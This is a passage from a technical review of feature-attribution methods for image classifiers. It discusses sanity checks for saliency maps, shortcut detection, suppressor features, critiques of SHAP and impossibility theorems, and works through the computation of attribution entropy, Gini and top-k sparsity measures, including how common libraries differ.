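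The original study did not test SHAP, but later ones tested related methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP maps change when the weights are random. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a small network, and the maps from its Shapley-based method and all the comparison methods broke down completely.

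However, SHAP probably shares some of IG's weakness. Black pixels get no credit when the reference is black, so a SHAP map of a white digit on a black background is confined to the digit's shape whatever the network's weights are, and the maps of two very different networks can look alike.

### Criticisms and repairs

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it, and a good method could fail the test. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. For one set of images, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. For another set, they placed two small photographs side by side, only one of which determined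 the label.

Guided Backprop passed on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example pictures rather than a large set of measurements, but a few clear cases are enough to show that Guided Backprop can be sensitive to the network. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One is that the test favours noise. A common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

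(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get a very low similarity and pass easily, although neither explains anything. This helps noisy gradient maps for the wrong reason.

Their other objection is that a correct map should keep some of its structure. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers ignore a pixel, no network built on top of them can respond to it. Suppose the lower layers of the four-region classifier compute min(x1 + x2, 1), x3 and x4, and the top layer multiplies them by 4, 2 and 2. Changing these weights to −1, 3 and 0.5 changes the gradient from (0, 0, 2, 2) to (0, 0, 3, 0.5). The wheels rightly stay at zero, because the saturation happens in the lower layers.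 The SHAP map from black changes from (2, 2, 2, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5, 3, 0), and region 4 rightly stays at zero.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that blurs patches of the image. Guided Backprop, which did badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG at predicting the effect of blurring patches. The randomisation test can still detect a map that does not depend on the network, but it is a poor way to rank methods that pass.

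Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes for the randomisation test in 2024. One averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing, to reduce the influence of random speckle. The other randomises the whole network and measures the increase in the map's complexity, for instance its entropy, so it needs no similarity measure. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead compares the routes by which importance flows back through the network. This comparison separated trained from randomised networks even when their maps looked similar.

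### Which conclusions about gradients and SHAP hold up

Plain gradients and SHAP both appear to depend on what the network has learned. The evidence for gradients comes from several networks and datasets. There is less evidence for SHAP, but SHAP maps made by covering parts of the image are calculated entirely from the network's scores, so they are very unlikely to be independent of it.

Some evidence also suggests that Shapley sampling is more faithful than IG or SmoothGrad on handwritten digits. Besides pixel flipping, Maess and colleagues used a measure that removes no pixels. It uses a map for every class and is higher when the maps vary in many ways instead of all following one dominant pattern. Shapley sampling scored 1.18, IG 1.14 and SmoothGrad 1.00, the same order as in pixel flipping. But both results come from one network and 100 digits, and Shapley sampling and IG tied on entropy.

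IG and SmoothGrad swapped ranks between digits and photographs on both measures, so their order does not generalise. The results also don't support a general claim that SHAP is more faithful than gradients, because SHAP with a black baseline has an advantage when the test blacks out regions, and the plain gradient has one when the test changes every pixel slightly. For a classifier that has to cope with covered objects, the relevant test covers regions with a fill that resembles whatever is likely to cover the objects.

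## Testing whether the maps show what the classifier relies on

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a network that told horses from cars, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. This became a well-known example of using attribution maps to find a shortcut, a clue that predicts the class in the training pictures but may not do so elsewhere. However, LRP might have highlighted the watermark even in a network that had never learned to use it, and the study had no such network as a control. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) included such a control.

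### The watermark study

Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 9,600 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. For one group of networks, a translucent white logo covered the top of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped distinguish dogs from cats. For a second group, the logo appeared on half of the pictures of each class, so it didn't help. A third group trained on pictures without the logo. Each group contained 25 networks, five for each of five ways of splitting the data.

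The study measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat picture. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Watermark in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
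| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had learned the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with Integrated Gradients (IG), GradientSHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backprop. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. With IG, the ratio on watermarked pictures was 1.85 for the shortcut networks and 1.68 for those trained with the watermark on half of each class. On the same pictures without the watermark, the ratios were about 1.1 and 1.0. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, also gave the watermark a ratio of about 1.7.

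Across all three groups, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly highlight whatever stands out in the picture and depend little on what the network learned.

The 3% figure compares the shortcut networks only with those that saw the watermark equally often in both classes. With the third group included, training explains 8% to 31% of the variation, because the networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance (2.38 for IG). The 3% figure also pools pictures with and without a watermark, and the large difference between them makes every other effect look small. A rough calculation from the published means and standard errors suggests that, among watermarked pictures alone,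 the clue explains about 11% of the variation for IG and 19% for one version of LRP. That is still too little to diagnose a network from a single map. Averages over 1,440 test pictures separate the groups, but someone with only one network has nothing to compare its average with.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. For one group of networks, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. The AUROC of the other networks, trained with brightness changes unrelated to the class or with none, stayed between 0.88 and 0.90.

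The networks received each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation, so Clark and colleagues could measure how much importance each method assigned to lightness. For every method except Deconvolution, brightening a picture raised this importance and darkening the picture lowered it, whatever the network had learned. This is strange for the shortcut networks, because darkness indicated an animal as strongly as brightness indicated a vehicle.

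### What the reference and the absolute values contribute

Part of this pattern follows from the choice of reference image. Clark and colleagues used a reference of zeros, which is black in the watermark study. Suppose the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.9 and the pixel's average derivative along the IG path stays at 1. With a black reference, the attribution rises from 0.4 to 0.9. With a white reference, it goes from −0.6 to −0.1, so its absolute value falls. The choice of reference therefore changes whether the watermark appears to gain or lose importance, even though the network responds to it in the same way.

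Clark and colleagues in effect tested this by inverting the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white, and training new networks, which performed equally well. The watermark now reduced the importance of the area it covered for GradientSHAP and one version of LRP in all three groups, and for IG in the two groups trained with watermarks. It still increased the area's importance for Deconvolution and the other version of LRP. Clark and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that most of the methods follow raw pixel values more than edges. For IG and GradientSHAP, however, inverting the encoding also changes the reference from black to white, so the maps explain the network's output relative to a different starting point. The brightness result has a similar explanation. A dark picture has lightness values close to zero, so lightness gets little credit when the reference is all zeros, even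 if the network treats darkness as a sign of an animal.

Taking absolute values also hides whether the watermark changes the dog score. Four watermark pixels with attributions of 1, 1, 1 and 1 add 4 points to the score, while attributions of 1, −1, 1 and −1 cancel out, but the absolute values add up to 4 in both cases. A shortcut network might produce the first pattern, and a network that has learned to disregard the watermark might produce the second.

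With the signs kept, IG would give the watermark's exact effect on the score. By completeness, each map sums to the picture's score minus the reference's score, so subtracting the sum for a picture without the watermark from the sum for the same picture with it gives the change in score. Clark and colleagues had both maps but took absolute values before measuring importance. Their study is therefore weaker evidence against signed IG than against the absolute maps that many people look at. Attribution entropy also discards the signs, so it has the same problem.

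A watermark can also affect a network that never learned to use it as a clue. The networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the pictures in each class had one, and to 0.85 when it was mostly on dogs. The logo covers part of the picture and adds sharp edges, which the network's filters respond to. The larger drop in the second case suggests that the watermark pushed scores towards "cat", because a push towards "dog" would have helped there, but this is uncertain because the standard deviation across networks was about 0.03. A map that highlights the watermark in such a network may correctly show its effect on the score, but this doesn't mean that the network learned a shortcut.

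The maps are harder to interpret for the networks trained with the watermark on half of the images in each class. Their AUROC was 0.89 with or without watermarks, yet IG still gave the watermark 1.68 times the average importance. The networks may have used the watermark, but not as evidence of the class.

### Suppressor features

A classifier can need a feature that reveals nothing about the class by itself. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with a signal s and a disturbance d:

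x1 = s + d and x2 = d, so y = x1 − x2 = s

If s is 3 and d is 5, then x1 is 8, x2 is 5 and the output is 3, which is the correct value of s. The value of x2 is only disturbance, so it doesn't help to guess s on its own, but the model needs it to remove the disturbance from x1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor. A translucent watermark could work in the same way if a network used the parts of the logo over plain background to subtract the logo from the dog's face.

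Gradients and SHAP both give x2 importance. The gradient is (1, −1), and the SHAP values from a reference of zeros are (8, −5). A suppressor can even rank first. If x1 = s + 3d, the correct rule is x1 − 3·x2, which gives x2 three times the weight of x1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for several attribution methods and finds that many of these methods can't give a suppressor zero importance when the features are correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that gradient methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights when the model is a weighted sum, so they highlight any feature with a large weight, including suppressors.

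Whether crediting x2 is an error depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the class, which makes any credit for x2 a false positive. But the model does rely on x2, since setting it to zero changes the output from 3 to 8.

The two properties can occur in any combination:

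| | Predicts the class by itself | Doesn't predict the class by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier uses it** | A watermark that the network learned as a shortcut | A suppressor such as x2 |
| **The classifier doesn't use it** | A clue that the network never picked up | Background that the network ignores |

Someone can find out whether a watermark predicts the class by counting how often it appears in each class, without running the network. Finding out whether the network uses the watermark requires adding or removing it and comparing the network's scores. Deletion tests can't replace the count, because they rate maps higher for highlighting a suppressor, a feature that doesn't predict the class on its own but whose removal damages the network's output.

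Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that merely subtracts a watermark could make it perform worse. To tell suppressors from shortcuts, they point to methods that combine a trained model with statistical tests of each feature on its own.

### Logical counterexamples to SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that SHAP can also mislead people about the model itself. They start from sets of features that guarantee a decision, meaning that if those features keep their values, the class stays the same whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if dropping any feature from it removes the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

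Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a classifier with four features that can each be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 for the inputs 0001, 0010 and 0100, and 0 for the other thirteen. For the input 0000, keeping features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees an output of 0, because 0000 and 1000 both give 0. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0.172, which is larger in absolute terms than the −0.120 that each of the three relevant features gets.

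This happens because SHAP also counts feature 1's effect when the other features are unknown. Here an absent feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With all four absent, the average output is 3/16. Fixing feature 1 at 0 raises the average to 3/8, because all three inputs with an output of 1 begin with 0. But when the other features are all fixed at 0, feature 1 makes no difference. Using a fixed reference doesn't solve the problem. With 1111 as the reference, feature 1 gets 0.25 and the others get −0.083 each.

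Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four such features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Counted over individual inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and ranked first in 0.16%.

Follow-up papers answer several objections to these examples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that counterexamples exist for any number of binary features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends them to features with more than two values and to more than two classes. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) addresses the objections that the examples might be rare, hand-picked cases and that they treat class labels as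 numbers.

A more basic reply is that relevance concerns which regions guarantee the label, while SHAP divides the score among the regions. Suppose the four-region classifier labels a picture "bicycle" when the score exceeds 3. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), either wheel guarantees that label by itself, so region 3 is irrelevant, although it contributes 2 of the 6 points. If the threshold is 5 instead, every minimal set of regions that guarantees the label contains region 3 and one wheel, so region 3 becomes relevant. The SHAP values for the score are (2, 2, 2, 0) at both thresholds.

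Huang and Marques-Silva give an argument that doesn't depend on their definition of relevance. They show that the smallest sets of changes that flip a decision never include an irrelevant feature. In the 0000 example, changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone flips the output, but changing feature 1 alone doesn't. Someone who used the SHAP ranking to decide what to change would start with the wrong feature. This is a good reason not to use SHAP for that purpose, but it doesn't show that SHAP divides the score incorrectly.

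In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) narrow their objection from Shapley's rule itself to the payoff that SHAP gives each coalition. If a coalition instead earns 1 when it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise, feature 1 gets nothing in the 0000 example and the other three get ⅓ each. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also keeps Shapley values but rejects existing implementations of SHAP where rigorous explanations are essential.

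Such repairs are difficult to apply to photographs. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes a related score based on counting the minimal sets that guarantee a decision, but concludes that the counting is intractable for almost every interesting kind of classifier.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on every attribution method that is complete (the attributions add up to the difference in score from the reference) and linear (the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each). IG and SHAP are both complete and linear, and they also give all the credit for a function of a single region to that region.

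Suppose part of a score depends only on one region, whose brightness is 0.5. This part is 0 when the region is black and 1 at the region's actual brightness. With a black reference, IG and SHAP both give the region an attribution of 1, but the score could have reached that value in different ways:

| How the score changes with brightness | Attribution | Effect of brightening the region slightly |
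|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 2 per unit of brightness | 1 | Score rises |
| Reaches 1 at a brightness of 0.4, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
| Reaches 1.2 at a brightness of 0.4, then falls by 2 per unit | 1 | Score falls |

Now suppose a user wants to know whether brightening the region slightly would raise the score, and has a rule for answering from the attribution. The proof then takes three steps:

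1. The attribution is the same in all three cases, so the rule must say "yes" equally often in all of them.
2. If it says "yes" 80% of the time, it is right 80% of the time when the score rises, but only 20% of the time when the score falls.
3. The two success rates therefore add up to 100% whatever the rule is, just as they would if the user ignored the map and guessed.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models flexible enough to contain such alternatives, a condition neural networks easily meet. The result also covers tasks such as checking whether a model uses a spurious feature or advising someone how to change an unfavourable decision.

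The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that IG and SHAP are no better than guessing for a typical trained network. Knowing more about the model also helps. If the score is a plain weighted sum, an attribution of 1 at a brightness of 0.5 means the weight is 2, which answers the user's question. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the right answer.

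However, the gradient doesn't show how small a change has to be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be computing. They prove that a gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, such as a limit on how quickly the gradient can change from one image to the next.

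Low attributions are no more reliable. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs functions that clearly depend on a feature even though its SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. This can happen because SHAP also evaluates combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the function's behavior on those combinations can cancel out the feature's contribution on real data. The paper shows that a zero value is trustworthy if it also holds for those combinations. For images, that would mean checking partly covered and mixed pictures as well as real ones.

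Correlated features cause a separate problem when the aim is to describe a type of classifier. Suppose two equally accurate networks recognise bicycles, one from the front wheel and the other from the back wheel. No single ranking can be faithful to both, because each network relies on a different wheel. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for correlated features, no ranking can be faithful, stable across equally good models and decisive about every pair of features. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. Averaging over many networks gives a stable result, but it may treat the wheels as equal, which is wrong for each of the two networks.

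### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A few runs of the four-region classifier show the effects of blacking out one wheel, blacking out both and brightening region 4, whereas no single map shows all three.

The direct test for the watermark is to run the classifier on each picture with and without the logo and compare the class scores. The AUROC comparison, a similar test, clearly exposed the shortcut where the maps had not. Direct tests can take many runs, about 20,000 in one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, but simpler questions need fewer. If a change affects at least 1% of pictures, testing it on 300 random pictures has a 95% chance of finding at least one affected picture.

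The main difficulty is knowing what to test. Clark and colleagues added the watermark themselves, but someone examining an unfamiliar network doesn't know which of many possible features might be a shortcut. An attribution map can suggest candidates, but the user still has to change those features and check the effect on the score. This method will miss a shortcut that the map gives little importance, such as one made of dark pixels when the reference image is black.

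## Computing attribution entropy

Deletion, randomisation and direct tests all require running the classifier again. Attribution entropy requires only a finished map. Bhatt and colleagues, who call it complexity, first divide each region's absolute attribution by the total, which gives region i a share p_i:

p_i = |a_i| / Σ_j |a_j|

They then take the Shannon entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ_i p_i · ln p_i

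Here a_i is the attribution of region i, ln is the natural logarithm, and both sums run over all N pixels or regions. A share of zero adds nothing to the entropy, because p · ln p approaches 0 as p approaches 0.

In information theory, Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with two coins in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693, while a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06. For an attribution map, the entropy H measures how unpredictable the result would be if we drew one region at random, with each region's probability equal to its share of the attribution. H is 0 if one region holds all the attribution and reaches its maximum, ln N, if all N regions have equal shares.

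H is easier to interpret when converted to the effective number of features, exp(H). If k regions have equal shares and the rest have none, H is ln k and the effective number is k. If the shares are uneven, the effective number falls between 1 and the number of regions with nonzero shares. The maps (2.1, 2, 1.9, 0) and (5.9, 0.06, 0.04, 0), which get the same deletion score, have effective numbers of 3.0 and 1.1.

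Dividing H by its maximum, ln N, gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect this ratio as long as H and its maximum use the same base, but it does affect H itself. With base 2, the fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit instead of 0.693 nats, and the effective number is 2^H instead of exp(H). If a paper reports an unnormalised entropy without its base, readers can't tell whether the value is in bits or nats, which differ by a factor of 1.44.

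### The four-region classifier

The maps of the image (1, 1, 1, 0) have these entropies:

| Map | Attributions | H | Effective number | H / ln 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0, 2, 2) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP from black | (2, 2, 2, 0) | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3 | 0.79 |
| SHAP from white | (0, 0, 0, −2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For SHAP from black, for example, the attributions add up to 6, so regions 1 to 3 each have a share of ⅓. Each region contributes −⅓ · ln ⅓ ≈ 0.366, and the three contributions add up to 1.10.

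One model and one image therefore give four answers, all calculated correctly. Gradient times input and SHAP from white have the same entropy, although the first puts all the attribution on region 3 and the second puts it all on region 4. Entropy doesn't depend on which regions receive the attribution, so equal entropy is no evidence that two maps agree.

Changing only SHAP's reference image can move the effective number from its minimum of 1 to its maximum of 4. The effective number is 1 with a white reference, 1.8 with the heavy blur, 2 with mid-grey and 3 with black. Averaging the maps from the black and white references gives (1, 1, 1, −1), which has an effective number of 4.

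Adding the same function to every class score also changes the gradient's entropy. Adding 10·x4, which gives (0, 0, 2, 12), lowers the effective number from 2 to 1.5. Adding −2·x3 − 2·x4 makes every attribution zero, which leaves the entropy undefined because computing the shares means dividing zero by zero. Software that avoids this by adding a tiny constant to every attribution would give the all-zero map the maximum entropy, ln 4. Counting such maps separately is safer.

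### Scaling, clipping and colour channels

Bhatt and colleagues' definition specifies absolute values, but much software processes a map before computing its entropy. The five-region map (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) has one region with evidence against the class, one with evidence for it and three with no effect. Its effective number depends on the processing:

| Processing | Values that enter the shares | Effective number |
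|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Min-max scaling | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1) | 3.8 |
| Clipping to between 0 and 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Softmax | (0.37, 1, 1, 1, 2.72) | 4.1 |
| None, signs kept | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | undefined |

Min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, gives the three irrelevant regions 60% of the total and the region with evidence against the class none. The distortion grows with the number of irrelevant pixels. In a map of 1,024 pixels with one value of −1, one of 1 and zeros everywhere else, min-max scaling raises the effective number from 2 to about 1,023. It also turns SHAP from white, (0, 0, 0, −2), into (1, 1, 1, 0), which removes all credit from the only region that had any and gives an effective number of 3, the same as for SHAP from black.

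Clipping replaces values beyond a limit with the limit. Setting negative values to 0 removes all evidence against the class, which is reasonable if the user wants to know how concentrated the supporting evidence is. For the map (1, 1, 1, −1), the effective number is 4 with absolute values, 3 for the positive part and 1 for the negative part. An upper limit is harder to justify because it flattens the peaks that make a map concentrated. With a limit of 1, (5.9, 0.06, 0.04, 0) becomes (1, 0.06, 0.04, 0), and its effective number rises from 1.1 to 1.4.

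Softmax is the formula that turns class scores into probabilities. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies it to attributions in a language model, where the players are the words the model can output, and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. Softmax has two drawbacks for image maps. It gives the smallest share to the most negative attribution, so region 4 in the SHAP map from white gets 4% of the total instead of all of it. The entropy also depends on the units of the attributions. The gradient (0, 0, 2, 2) has an effective number of 2.9 under softmax, but doubling every value lowers it to 2.2. Dividing by the sum gives 2 in both cases.

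Colour adds another choice. Take the earlier example of pixel A, with derivatives of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and pixel B, with 0.7, 0 and 0:

| How the channels combine | Pixel A | Pixel B | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.93 |
| Average, then absolute value | 0.07 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| Not at all (six separate values) | | | 3.45 |

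Averaging signed values across channels makes pixel A's values cancel, so pixel B gets most of the attribution. Keeping the channels separate means computing entropy over six colour values instead of two pixels, which raises the maximum from ln 2 to ln 6.

### Pixels, regions and resized maps

Entropy depends strongly on how finely a map divides the picture. Suppose each of the four regions consists of 256 pixels that split its attribution equally. The entropy of every map then rises by ln 256, about 5.55, and the effective number grows 256-fold. For SHAP from black, the effective number goes from 3 regions to 768 pixels, although the classifier and the explanation are unchanged. If a region's pixels have unequal attributions of the same sign, the increase is between 0 and 5.55.

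A gradient map with one value per pixel will therefore almost always have higher entropy than a SHAP map with one value per region, which is another reason to sum the gradient within SHAP's regions before comparing the two. Enlarging a map has the same effect as splitting its regions. For example, enlarging a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid to 224 by 224 pixels by copying each cell's value raises the entropy by ln 1,024, about 6.93.

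Normalised entropy still depends on how finely the picture is divided. When each region is split into 256 pixels, it rises from 0.79 to 0.96 for SHAP from black, and from 0 to 0.80 for a map with all its attribution in one region. The effective number divided by N, which is the effective fraction of the picture, stays constant. For SHAP from black, it is ¾ before and after the split. The effective fraction is also easier to read for large pictures. In a photograph of 50,176 pixels, a map that spreads its attribution evenly over 1% of the pixels has a normalised entropy of 0.57, and one that spreads it evenly over half of them has 0.94.

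### Averages over several maps

The entropy of an average map can differ from the average of the maps' entropies. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of the maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features, ln 2. They wanted to combine several explanation methods without making the result more complex, so they couldn't simply average the maps. One of their procedures starts from each map and moves towards the average one feature at a time, as long as the entropy keeps falling. Another searches for the blend of two maps with the lowest entropy.

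If all attributions are positive and every map has the same total, the entropy of the average map is at least the average of the individual entropies. It can be lower if the attributions have mixed signs. For example, the maps (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have an entropy of ln 2, but their average is (1, 0), which has an entropy of 0. Averaging maps over noisy copies of an image, reference images or retrained networks can therefore produce a map that is more or less concentrated than the individual maps.

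The same choice arises for a test set. Averaging the maps of all pictures before computing entropy mostly measures whether the important regions are in the same place across pictures. Computing the entropy of each map and then averaging shows how concentrated a typical map is. The order of averaging and exponentiation matters too, though less. For two maps with effective numbers of 3 and 1, the average effective number is 2, while the exponential of their average entropy is 1.7.

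### What common libraries compute

The *Complexity* metric in Xplique, a TensorFlow library of attribution methods, follows Bhatt and colleagues' formula. It takes absolute values, divides them by their sum and uses the natural logarithm. If the map has colour channels, Xplique averages them before taking absolute values, so positive and negative values can cancel, as they did for pixel A. The maximum score is the logarithm of the number of pixels.

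Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, also uses Bhatt and colleagues' measure. It warns users that the score is likely to depend on whether they normalise the map and take absolute values. According to its documentation, Quantus by default takes absolute values and divides by the largest one when computing a related measure, the Gini index. That division doesn't change the entropy, because the shares don't depend on the scale.

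In Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, the plain gradients of an 18-layer network on 17 photographs had entropies from 10.34 to 10.57, close to the maximum of 10.82 for 50,176 pixels. This spread of 0.23 corresponds to effective numbers from about 31,000 to 39,000 pixels, or 62% to 77% of the picture. A map of random noise, with an independent, normally distributed value for each pixel, would score about 10.54, or 75%. The tutorial also counts the pixels whose attribution exceeds 0.00001. For nearly every picture, all 50,176 do, so a plain count of nonzero pixels is useless here.

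xaitk-saliency's *Entropy*, from another toolkit for image explanations, works differently. By default it applies min-max scaling, so it gives (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) an effective number of 3.8 instead of 2. If the user sets a clipping range, it clips without rescaling. A range of 0 to 1 keeps the supporting evidence and a range of −1 to 0 keeps the opposing evidence. Both work, because a negative value divided by a negative total is a positive share. The documentation also suggests a range of −1 to 1 for the full map, but with mixed signs some shares come out negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Users who want Bhatt and colleagues' entropy should take absolute values themselves and set a range that starts at 0 and includes the largest value.

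*Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a worked example for nrtk, a toolkit for testing classifiers on degraded images, shows how easily such problems go unnoticed. It simulates camera shake on two small pictures and compares the entropy of the saliency maps, using min-max scaling or clipping and base-2 logarithms. According to the accompanying text, the entropy of the full map hardly changes as the picture gets worse because positive and negative evidence offset each other. Min-max scaling may be a simpler explanation, since it can push the entropy of a signed map close to the maximum whatever the map shows. However, the published output contains no entropies, because the code calculates each one and then discards it, leaving every entropy entry as "nan" ("not a number").

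BEExAI, a benchmark library for explanations, standardises the entropy by the number of features, N, to get a score between 0 and 1. Users should check the divisor used for such a score, because dividing by ln N gives an even map a score of 1, whereas dividing by N would give an even map of four regions only 0.35.

### Other quantities with similar names

Image processing has an older measure also called entropy. Chen, in *Source code for pyiqa.archs.entropy_arch*, computes it for greyscale pictures to describe texture. It is the entropy of a histogram that counts the pixels at each brightness. Applied to an attribution map, it measures how varied the values are, not how concentrated they are. The maps (2, 2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0) each contain one value three times and another once, so both have a histogram entropy of 0.56, but their attribution entropies are ln 3 and 0. The map (2, 2, 2,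 2) has the minimum histogram entropy, 0, and the maximum attribution entropy, ln 4.

Confusing the entropy of a saliency map's histogram with entropy computed directly from its values can reverse a conclusion. The xaitk-saliency documentation associates high entropy with complex, detailed information and low entropy with uniform regions. That description fits histogram entropy, but the function computes entropy directly from the map's values, so a uniform map scores highest.

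The entropy of the predicted probabilities measures the classifier's uncertainty between classes. With a bicycle score of 6 and a single rival class whose score is 0, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002, and their entropy is only 0.017, whether the attribution map has an effective number of 1 or 3.

Some methods use Shapley values to explain this uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses the entropy of the prediction as the game's payoff, so a feature gets credit for changing how uncertain the prediction is. In the paper's example, one feature sets the average of an outcome and another sets how widely the outcome varies around that average. Standard SHAP assigns the second feature no credit, although it determines how far the prediction can be trusted. Koenen and colleagues extend the idea to models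 that predict several connected quantities, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. Both methods produce an attribution map, which has its own attribution entropy.

Entropy can also be part of the attribution method. Myana and colleagues modify Integrated Gradients by giving every pixel a weight at each point on the path. The weights must favour pixels with large squared gradients to a required degree, and the method chooses the most even weights that do, meaning those with the highest entropy. This entropy describes the weights at one point on the path, not the finished map.

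### The Gini index, top-k share and six criteria for sparsity

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its wealth, and it works for attributions too. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest, c_(1) to c_(N), the formula is:

G = 1 − 2 · Σ_k [c_(k) / Σ_j c_j] · (N − k + ½) / N

Unlike entropy, G increases as attribution becomes more concentrated. If k of the N regions share the attribution equally and the rest have none, G is 1 − k/N. SHAP from black therefore scores 0.25, the plain gradient 0.5, and the two maps with a single important region 0.75. G approaches 1 only as the number of regions goes to infinity. Xplique's *Sparseness* uses an equivalent formula.

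The top-k share, an even simpler measure, is the fraction of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the k largest values. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses a version that counts only positive attributions. The top-k share depends on k and doesn't change when attribution moves within the top k or within the rest.

These measures don't always rank maps in the same order:

| Map | Effective number | Gini index | Top-one share | Top-two share |
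|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| (11, 1, 1, 1) | 2.1 | 0.54 | 79% | 86% |

The first map is more concentrated by entropy and the top-two share, but the second is more concentrated by the Gini index and the top-one share. Entropy puts more weight on the small attributions in the second map, which matters for photographs because most of their pixels have small attributions.

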